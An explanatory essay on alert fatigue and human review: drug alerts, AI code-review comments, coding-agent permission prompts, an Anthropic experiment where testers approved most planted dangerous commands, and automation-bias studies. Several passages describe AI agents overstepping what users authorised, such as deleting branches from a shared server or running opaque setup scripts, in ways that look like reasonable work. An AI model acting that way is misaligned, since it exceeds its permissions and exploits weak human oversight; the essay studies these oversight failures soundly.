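Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were justified and almost none of the kidney overrides were. A hospital that tracked only override rates would miss this difference. It would worry most about the alerts that suggest a substitute from the approved drug list, because clinicians override those most often, even though a wrong decision there often does little harm beyond the added expense.

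Whether an override is appropriate is also a matter of judgement. For drug interaction alerts, the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed found that between 0% and 95% of overrides were appropriate. Nanji and colleagues found 12% in outpatient practices and 62% in a later study at a teaching hospital. These differences more likely come from the criteria, the patients and the alerts than from careless rating, since raters within the same study agreed closely. For example, clinicians often give "will monitor" as their reason, and whether that justifies an override depends on someone then doing the monitoring.

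Few researchers have studied what happened to the patients. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review assessed clinical outcomes. Poly and colleagues found five studies that examined adverse drug events, and list all five as reporting more of these events after inappropriate overrides. Three of the five took place in intensive care, where a wrong dose is more likely to cause harm than elsewhere. So some overrides hurt people, but nobody can calculate how many from the override rate.

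### Fatigue, distrust or overload

*Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. Only one review had such criteria, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, which treats the suspected cause as the effect. Only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were appropriate.

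Ray and colleagues would instead test whether appropriate responses fall and stay below an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. This measure can understate the decline when most warnings are false. With the 585 warnings described above, a fresh reviewer might respond appropriately to 90% of both the true and the false ones. A reviewer who has given up and dismisses everything still responds appropriately 85% of the time, because 85% of the warnings are false. The measure drops by only five points, while the share of true warnings the reviewer acts on drops from 90% to zero. Researchers should therefore report responses to true warnings separately. They also need a baseline, which is hard to find among doctors who have already been dismissing alerts for ten years.

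Such a fall could have at least two causes. One is habituation, in which people stop noticing warnings that keep recurring, however accurate they are. Another is rational discounting, in which people learn that the warnings are often wrong and give them less weight. Attention can also decline within a single session of checking, but that effect is shorter-lived than the other two.

The remedy depends on why doctors override alerts. If they have stopped noticing an alert because they see it so often, changing how it looks or no longer repeating it should help. If they notice it but discount it because it is often wrong, the detector has to improve. Making the alert more noticeable will work only until they discover that it is as unreliable as before.

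An experiment could separate habituation from discounting by varying the number of warnings and their accuracy independently. If people are habituating, those who see more warnings should miss more of them, even when nearly all are real. If people are discounting the warnings, they should respond to a steady share of them once they know the tool's record, and that share should rise when the tool becomes more accurate. A few weeks without warnings should restore attention lost through habituation, but would give people no new reason to trust the tool.

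Hospital records allow a rougher test for fatigue. Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more plausible explanation when clinicians override every type of alert at a similar rate. In Nanji and colleagues' data, override rates ranged from 24% to 85% by alert type, so clinicians were making distinctions, though often bad ones. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have underestimated the interaction alerts because of misjudgement or poor design. In that case, hospitals would gain more by clearly showing how severe an interaction is than by cutting the number of alerts. The test isn't decisive, since clinicians might override all types equally because all are equally useless, or might habituate to one very common alert while still reading the rest.

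Ancker and colleagues (2017) tested the explanations more directly in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when they received more of them in one visit, and when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. Their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although simple habituation would predict a decline. A repeated reminder gives a doctor little new information, so ignoring it looks like discounting. The effect of many reminders in one visit may have a third explanation, overload, since the doctor has less time for each.

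*Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine qualitative studies, found that general practitioners complained about the number of alerts, doubted their accuracy and relevance, and said consultations were too short to deal with them. They also valued alerts that prompted a needed decision, and some worried after ignoring one. Interviews can't establish which of these problems leads doctors to ignore the most alerts, because a doctor who closes an alert in half a second may not know why.

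An alert's effect can fade for reasons other than fatigue. *Reducing the receipt of contraindicated medications in patients with Parkinson disease* (2023) describes a hospital alert about drugs that can be dangerous for these patients. Use of the drugs nearly halved in the first three months, but the reduction was much smaller over the next nine. Pharmacists had also been more involved in the first three months, so the effect may have faded because they became less involved rather than because staff began ignoring the alert.

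On balance, the evidence fits discounting and overload somewhat better than pure habituation. Most of this evidence comes from observing clinicians at work, where the number of alerts, their quality and the time available all change together.

### Fewer and better warnings

If poor warnings are much of the problem, hospitals should be able to improve how staff respond by removing some. They can let only serious alerts interrupt staff, send each alert to the person best placed to handle it, or switch off alerts that rarely matter.

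*Tiering drug–drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same interaction database. One sorted its alerts into tiers by severity, and the other showed them all alike. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the first hospital and 34% at the second, but the first hospital did not let them override those alerts, so the 100% figure doesn't measure attention. The middle tier is better evidence, because clinicians could override those alerts and still accepted 29% of them, compared with 10% at the other hospital. Blocking an order outright can also be dangerous. In the warfarin trial, it made patients wait too long for a drug they needed.

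Hussain and colleagues (2019) reviewed 39 studies and put their conclusion in the title, *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design and clinical role tailoring*. Role tailoring might mean, for instance, sending an alert to a pharmacist instead of interrupting the doctor. Ray and colleagues report that the review's alert measures were acceptance and override rates. Higher acceptance is encouraging, but it could also mean that clinicians had started following irrelevant alerts.

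*Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that clinicians in intensive care override about 90% of interaction alerts, and that 84% of those overrides appear appropriate because the alerts are minor. Doctors in intensive care may combine risky drugs on purpose and watch the patient closely. In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) planned a trial of alerts adapted to this setting. The trial looked at the drugs patients received and used a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to the new system one after another in random order, so that each unit also serves as its own comparison.

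The tailored system warned doctors only about highly relevant interactions. Among 9,887 patients, staff gave 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations and properly monitored more of the remaining ones. Patients also spent less time in intensive care. The gain is modest, but it is better evidence than a change in override rates, which doctors can produce just by clicking a different button.

A stricter threshold misses more faults, but reviewers may still stop more of them if they act on a larger share of the true warnings. Suppose a stricter threshold in the worked example raises specificity from 95% to 99% and lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The reviewer now receives 179 warnings, 80 of them true, instead of 585 with 90 true. If better odds persuade reviewers to act on 70% of the true warnings instead of 40% (both rates are invented), they stop 56 faults instead of 36. If they still acted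 on only 40%, they would stop 32, fewer than before. A hospital should therefore measure responses after the change and not assume that they have improved.

Poly and colleagues suggest starting with alerts about duplicate drugs, allergies and the approved drug list, because clinicians so often have good reason to override them. But switching off a whole category would be a mistake. In Nanji and colleagues' data, clinicians accepted 23% of allergy alerts and wrongly overrode another 6%, so if the accepted alerts were sound, nearly three in ten mattered. A narrower rule could drop an allergy alert when the patient has already taken the same drug without a reaction, which is one of the most common reasons clinicians give for overriding these alerts.

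### Comments from code-review bots

Programmers now receive a similar stream of warnings. When someone proposes a change to a project's code (a pull request), an AI reviewer may comment on lines it flags as faulty. The author can fix the code, dispute the comment, or ignore it.

Three studies of public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, differ widely on what happens after an AI tool comments on code. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge whether later edits dealt with each comment. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations, many of which contained a proposed replacement for the code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of 54,713 AI comments people marked as resolved.

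| Study | What counted as acting on a comment | AI reviewers | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Later edits dealt with at least part of it | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The final code moved towards the proposed replacement | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked it as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | Not compared |

The high figures in the last row are less informative than they seem, because a developer can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, just to clear it from the page. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of a company's review bot, developers were supposed to choose "Won't Fix" or "Closed" for comments they had not acted on, but the researchers suspected that some chose "Resolved" anyway. Developers also sometimes accept feedback without marking the comment as resolved. Cynthia and colleagues found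 this in 114 of the 470 discussions they read under unresolved comments.

Sun and colleagues studied older tools, many of them running on models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their lowest figures are out of date. About 40% of the comments they analysed from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion. Some only summarised the change, and others gave vague advice, such as telling the author to test thoroughly. Tools that commented on a particular block of code did better than those that reviewed a whole file.

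In Zhong and colleagues' data, which run to November 2025, the gap between AI and human reviewers was still wide. Human reviewers proposed replacement code in 21% of their conversations and AI reviewers in 57%, so part of the gap may exist because people proposed code only when they were sure. The gap also narrows if any related edit counts. Such an edit followed about 48% of the conversations that a person opened about human-written code and that involved no AI, compared with about 25% of those that an AI reviewer opened and that went no further.

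Nearly all the code that these AI reviewers examined came from human accounts, although some of it was probably AI-written. There is much less evidence on warnings about openly AI-written work. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Ferdous and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests from AI agents, including 98 that only bots had reviewed and that developers had then abandoned. It searched the comments on those 98 for keywords indicating a serious problem, such as a crash or a security flaw. In 60.2% of the pull requests, no more than 30% of the comments contained such a keyword.

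The study's data can't establish the researchers' conclusion that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. The researchers did not measure the comments on pull requests that succeeded, which may have been just as noisy. Perhaps nobody much wanted these changes, which would explain both why no human reviewed them and why developers abandoned them. A keyword count also doesn't measure positive predictive value (the share of warnings that are correct), because a comment that mentions a crash can be wrong.

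When developers explain why they ignored an AI reviewer, their reasons are mostly about the substance of its suggestion. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected code suggestions that had received replies. Of these, 28.7% were wrong and another 16.4% were unnecessary. But in 24.0% of cases the developer fixed the problem in a different way, and in 11.2% the developer claimed to have fixed it, though the researchers found no matching edit. In at least a third of cases, the warning was apparently useful even though the developer rejected the suggested fix. Counting every rejection as a false alarm would therefore make the AI reviewers look less accurate than they were.

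Cynthia and colleagues found that developers most often left an AI reviewer's comment unresolved because they had written the code that way on purpose. Experienced members of the project gave 72% of these explanations. The AI tool lacked information about the team's decision, much as a drug alert may not account for a patient having tolerated the same combination for years. Developers simply dismissed the comment as worthless in only 11 of the 470 discussions.

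These explanations come from the minority who reply. Of the 15,652 unresolved comments in Cynthia and colleagues' data, only 1,056 received any reply. In Zhong and colleagues' data, the AI reviewer made the final comment in at least 85% of the conversations it opened. Someone who has stopped reading the comments doesn't write back to explain why, so the replies would reveal discounting much more readily than habituation.

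Developers say they do read AI comments on the code they review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company. Of 1,202 who described how they responded to such comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, 56% said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% said they mostly ignored them. People tend to overstate their diligence, and the 89% did not necessarily check every comment. Still, few seem to have stopped reading the comments altogether.

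Developers act more readily on comments that take little effort to apply. In Cynthia and colleagues' study, developers accepted 75.5% of comments that came with a ready-made fix and 64.6% of those without one. Sun and colleagues found that short comments, comments containing code, and reviews that a developer had requested were more likely to lead to changes. These findings don't show that the comments were right, since a one-click fix is just as easy to accept when it is wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that adopted AI suggestions made code slightly longer and more complex than adopted human suggestions did.

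## What happens when people approve one request after another

Unlike drug alerts and code-review comments, permission prompts appear even when nothing seems wrong. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the user should refuse one prompt that looks much like the other 999. Psychologists have studied three effects that could lead people to miss it: attention drops during long periods of monitoring, people stop looking at messages they have seen many times, and they overlook rare events.

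### Long watches, familiar messages and rare targets

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts how Norman Mackworth began investigating in 1943 why British air force operators were missing German submarines on their airborne radar. In his laboratory version of the job, participants watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial and reported when it jumped two steps instead of one. The test lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive and avoid mistakes.

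Participants detected fewer of the double jumps after the first half hour, a decline called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes also reduced it markedly. A company that only tells its programmers to read prompts more carefully will probably not achieve much.

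A permission prompt stays on the screen until the programmer answers it, unlike Mackworth's signal, which lasted only a moment. A programmer who looks away will not miss the prompt, but can answer it with a keystroke without reading it.

Researchers have studied habituation using computer security warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) measured how people responded to 25.4 million real warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Users clicked through only 7% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, but in Chrome they clicked through 70.2% of the warnings that the browser could not verify a site's identity.

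The number of warnings probably doesn't explain this gap. Over about a month, Chrome installations with at least one identity warning averaged 3.7 of them, and those with at least one malware warning averaged 2.8. Accuracy differed much more. Nearly all the malware warnings were correct, whereas identity warnings often appear because a legitimate site has set up its certificate badly. Among the identity warnings, users clicked through the most common kind most often (81.8% of the time) and most quickly. Akhawe and Felt attribute this to warning fatigue, but people may also have learned that this kind was often a false alarm.

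*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) came closer to isolating habituation. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones, using what they believed was an independent app store. The researchers had told them not to install any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had quizzed them on the list. The students refused 87% of these apps at first and 64% by the end.

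Refusals fell to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance. Students were randomly assigned to the two groups, and the warnings were equally accurate in both, so distrust can't easily explain the 21-point difference. Distrust may explain some of the decline in the second group, since students could have noticed that nothing bad happened after they installed a forbidden app. Students saw only about five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. People can therefore habituate without seeing hundreds of prompts, and even when the danger is common.

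In a companion experiment, 15 people rated warnings while in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. As the warnings recurred, their eyes rested on fewer points and the visual areas of their brains responded less. Their attention recovered only partly overnight. Anderson, Vance and colleagues, who found the same drop in brain activity in an earlier study, conclude that habituation does not come from laziness or carelessness.

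The third effect is that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for a target that was only sometimes present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

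An airport-screening game provides a more extreme example. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players may also have been worse at recognising the rarest items because they had hardly ever seen them, so inattention may not explain the whole gap.

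Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that participants missed rare targets mainly when thinking about something else (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). People may also demand more evidence before they report something rare. This is partly sensible, because when dangerous commands are rare, most suspicious-looking ones are harmless, just as most warnings are false.

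### Anthropic's experiment with a planted command

Anthropic published its experiment with 1,053 paid testers in August 2026. It hired them through a research vendor for a coding study, which they did in an environment set up for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

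The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points). An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including nearly all of those the testers refused.

People who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. Fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because even the early group approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some testers may have been in the habit of approving prompts before the study began, and others may not have understood the command.

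Vance and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The closeness to the earlier figure of 13.6% is probably a coincidence, but both experiments suggest that people can respond to a familiar message without taking in what it says.

The decline from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the length of the sessions or when the command appeared. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the late group would contain more careless people, and the decline would overstate the effect of repetition. If careless testers tended to finish early, the decline would understate it. Even if the command appeared at a random point, only people with long sessions could have seen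 it after 50 prompts, and their tasks may have been different.

Anthropic also does not report the size of the late group. If the group contained 100 people, an observed rate of 5% would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

It is also unclear what changed in the testers. Klein and Feltmate describe a long dispute over whether people on a long watch become worse at telling signals from non-signals or merely more reluctant to report a signal. Researchers measure the ability to tell them apart with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"). For permission prompts, it would be:

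d′ = z(share of dangerous prompts refused) − z(share of harmless prompts refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person refuses dangerous and harmless prompts equally often. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the harmless prompts in its experiment, so the table uses invented rates for them.

| | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused (invented) | d′ |
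|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 |
| Late, if refusals of harmless prompts stay the same | 5% | 3% | 0.24 |
| Late, if refusals of harmless prompts fall too | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 |

In the second row, testers have lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. In the third, they can tell them apart as well as before but are more reluctant to refuse anything. Testers who had stopped reading some of the prompts would also refuse fewer commands of both kinds. Clearer prompts might help people who can't tell the commands apart, but would do little for people who don't read the prompts.

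### How well the result applies to real work

The artificial workspace probably made testers less careful than they would be at work. The projects weren't theirs, so they would lose nothing by approving the deletion of files. Research on browser warnings suggests that people do take more risks when they have less to lose. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study by Schechter and colleagues in which 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a banking site, but only 36% of those who were using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task.

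The lack of a personal stake could also lower the catch rate by making testers less motivated. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that people miss fewer rare targets when they care about the task for its own sake, and testers paid to complete a coding study may not have cared much about the prompts. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than a programmer working alone.

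The planted command may also have been easier to catch than a real one. It was clearly dangerous, and because only the text of the prompt changed, it may have had nothing to do with the task. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026), 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully. Real mistakes by agents are often less conspicuous. Anthropic writes that when an agent oversteps what the user authorised, its action tends to look like reasonable problem-solving. For example, if a user had just asked the agent to clean up old branches, a command to delete them from the shared server would not look odd.

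Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so nobody could learn from an earlier mistake. A programmer who has already lost a day's work to an agent may read prompts more carefully for a while, so the experiment could understate how well experienced users do. A single observation per person also can't show whether about one tester in seven is reliably careful or whether everyone is careful about one time in seven. A company could select good reviewers only in the first case.

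Anthropic wanted to replace the prompts and published the results when it made the classifier the default, so it had an interest in people scoring low and the classifier scoring high. Using an outside vendor gave Anthropic less control over how answers were recorded, but not over which commands were chosen. In a test Anthropic reported in March 2026, the classifier caught 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, compared with 89% in this experiment. The planted commands may have been easier to catch, although the March sample was small and the classifier may have improved since.

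The human score also depends on the design of the prompt. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products ask for approval by showing a raw command on one line, the least informative format it examined. Explaining what the command would do might have raised the human score. The experiment compared the classifier with ordinary prompts, not with the best human review a company could arrange.

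Programmers working on their own projects probably catch more than 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, mainly because they have something to lose. But even if the artificial setting had doubled the approval rate, they would still approve about 43% of them.

Anthropic also examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Manual approval therefore lets some serious harm through even when people are working on their own projects. The comparison doesn't show that the classifier caused the lower rate, because users chose their own mode and people with riskier projects may have preferred manual approval.

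An independent experiment by Yan, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), suggests that people also approve overreaching actions for reasons other than long sessions and rare dangers. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the task required. According to Salerno and colleagues, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. With so few actions to review and so many of them overreaching, neither the number of prompts nor the rarity of danger explains the approvals well. The participants may not have recognised the actions as overreach, or may not have minded them.

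### What a high approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Anthropic takes such a high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The experiment makes this plausible, but a perfect reviewer would also approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The table compares four imaginary reviewers who each receive 100,000 prompts, 100 of them dangerous.

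| Reviewer | Harmless prompts refused | Dangerous prompts refused | Approval rate | Share of dangerous prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 100 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 2,997 | 3 | 97% | 3% |
| Is alert to danger and also fussy | 2,910 | 90 | 97% | 90% |

The last two reviewers approve prompts at the same rate, but one catches thirty times as many dangerous commands as the other. A high approval rate would prove that people were missing many of the dangerous commands only if such commands were common. For example, if 10% of prompts were for dangerous commands and users approved 97% of all prompts, they would approve at least 70% of the dangerous commands.

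The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or a different mix of commands may have reached the user. The counting method can also change the rate even when behaviour stays the same. Akhawe and Felt describe someone who turns back from one suspicious website but visits another nine times. Firefox remembered the user's decision and would have recorded a 50% click-through rate, while Chrome asked each time and would have recorded 90%. Similarly, if a Claude Code user tells the software to stop asking about a command, later uses of that command don't count in the approval figures.

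The same problem appears in reviews of AI-written code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. Between the first tenth and the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

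Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who were merely learning to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, since a reviewer who reads good code carefully may have nothing to say about it. Better code would therefore produce both more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and they acknowledge that they can't rule out this explanation.

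Practitioners' own accounts are more direct evidence, although people may be reluctant to admit carelessness. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission prompts. Of these, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they paid more attention to requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. This is a reasonable use of limited attention if people can recognise the dangerous requests at a glance.

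### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it begins a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic cites this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more, and there are good reasons to think they do. Each plan covers many actions, so users see fewer plans than prompts and have less chance to get used to approving them. Plans are also usually written in ordinary language and describe the user's goal, while a command may be hard even for a programmer to interpret.

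A short command can be as opaque as a long one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and found that uninformative approval prompts had contributed to 31. In one case, an agent requested approval for a routine-looking command to run a setup script, but approving it allowed the agent to run whatever code the script contained.

Frequent rejection may help keep people attentive. Users who want to change four plans in ten have a reason to read the next one, but a user who has approved the last hundred commands without trouble has little reason to keep reading them.

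Users can reject a plan because they prefer a different design, forgot to mention a requirement or want a smaller change, so the 39% doesn't show that they are good at finding dangers in plans. A fair comparison would plant equally dangerous steps in plans and in commands and count how many of those steps people catch in each.

Plans also leave out important details. "Remove branches that are no longer needed" is a sensible step in a plan, but only the command shows whether the agent will delete them from the user's own machine or from the shared server. A user who reads every plan but no commands would not notice that the agent was about to delete them from the wrong place.

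### Switching the prompts off

Agents often interrupt users to ask for approval, and many users turn these requests off. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that approving requests defeats the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had let the agent act without asking. Users who kept the requests on could face hundreds of prompts in a session.

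Anthropic's figures suggest that users commonly turn off some or all approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used the bypass mode or told the software to stop asking about a type of shell command. Users can also write rules that allow certain commands automatically. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

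Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules such as one allowing any command run through Python. The second kind looks narrower but gives an agent almost as much freedom, because it can write a Python program that deletes files or sends them elsewhere and run it without asking.

Bypassing the prompts is sometimes reasonable. If an agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it, a bad command can do little damage. Several practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to prompts in sandboxes for this reason. But sandboxes take work to maintain, and Anthropic notes that tasks that need network access or the user's own machine break the isolation. On an ordinary computer, a user who turns off the prompts cannot stop a bad command before it runs unless another safeguard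 is in place.

On average, users may lose little protection by going without prompts, because they caught few dangerous commands even with them. If a quarter of sessions had no prompts and users caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in the rest, the overall share caught would fall only to about 10%, assuming dangerous commands were equally common in both groups. Someone who used to read the prompts loses much more protection.

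A broad rule can also be harder to notice than a full bypass. Prompts still appear for other commands, so users may believe they are checking the agent's work while some of its most powerful commands run without review.

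## Automation bias and its opposite, unwarranted distrust

Reviewers who look at an AI output before deciding can still rely on it too much or too little. Those who rely on it too much can make commission errors, by following wrong advice, or omission errors, by missing a problem because the software did not flag it. For example, when a program marks suspect regions on a head scan, a radiologist might diagnose a bleed because the program marked a harmless shadow (a commission error) or overlook a real bleed in an unmarked region (an omission error). Checking every mark carefully would prevent the first error but not the second, because nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to search the rest of the scan.

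### The flight simulator experiments

The best-known demonstration of both errors comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999). Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed certain points on a map or when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always right.

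The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

They followed the aid even though they underestimated it. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

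The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. In the NASA report's figures, students without the aid did better only on the events that the aid got wrong, although the abstract of the 1999 paper reports that they outperformed those who had it.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka had some work alone and others in crews of two, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The crews made about as many errors of each kind as the students working alone. But the second student in each crew also had multiplication problems to do, so a colleague with no other task might still help.

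In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such errors mainly to attention. People with several tasks have to divide their attention, and they give less of it to whatever the software seems to be handling. In the simulator, the joystick needed constant attention, while the gauges needed little as long as the aid announced most events. A student who rarely looked at the gauges would miss events the aid didn't announce and wouldn't notice when the gauges contradicted its directives.

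This account fits the omission errors well, but one of Skitka's results complicates it. If students had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better, but they didn't measurably do so. Some of that attention may not have gone to anything useful. Lack of attention is also a weaker explanation when people have only one task and all the evidence in front of them, as in some more recent experiments.

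### Physicians given faulty advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether training in AI protects physicians from its mistakes. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

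Three other physicians, who did not know the group assignments, scored the diagnostic reasoning. The group given some faulty advice averaged 73.3%, and the group given error-free advice averaged 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' leading diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases in the first group and 90.5% in the second.

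These averages cover all six patients, including the three for whom both groups received good advice. If the whole gap came from the other three patients, the gap for them was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores for those three patients were about 40 points lower.

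The 40-point gap may overstate how much worse the physicians given faulty recommendations did than they would have done alone, because the comparison group received correct advice, which probably raised its scores. Even a physician who spotted every error and ignored the faulty recommendations would have had less help than that group. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by bad advice from the loss of good advice.

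Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection, that any misleading information would have this effect. A physician who receives a mistaken opinion from a respected colleague may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias.

An experiment could settle this by giving some physicians identical recommendations but telling them that an experienced colleague wrote them. If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points under either label, attributing the advice to AI would make no difference. If it lowered them by 14 points under the AI label and by 5 under the colleague's, the other 9 points would be specific to AI. A group given no advice would show how much the wrong recommendations lowered scores compared with working alone.

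Hospitals that depend on physicians to catch AI errors have a problem whichever explanation is right, but the explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. A course about the weaknesses of language models might reduce undue respect for AI. It would do less for people who are easily swayed by any answer they see before forming their own. Survey researchers studied that second problem before modern AI existed, in their work on "dependent verification", in which a checker sees the original answer while checking it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) uses that work as the framework for an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions.

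Physicians also miss errors in text they are about to send under their own names. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the physicians could edit any draft before sending it. On average, they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician dealt with all four. Afterwards, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

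The rarity of errors can't explain these misses, since more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Some faulty drafts stated something false, while others left out something the patient needed to know. Omissions may be harder to catch, because a physician can check a statement against the patient's record but has to think of a missing warning unaided. The simulation did not show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made writing the replies themselves.

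### Scores labelled as coming from an AI

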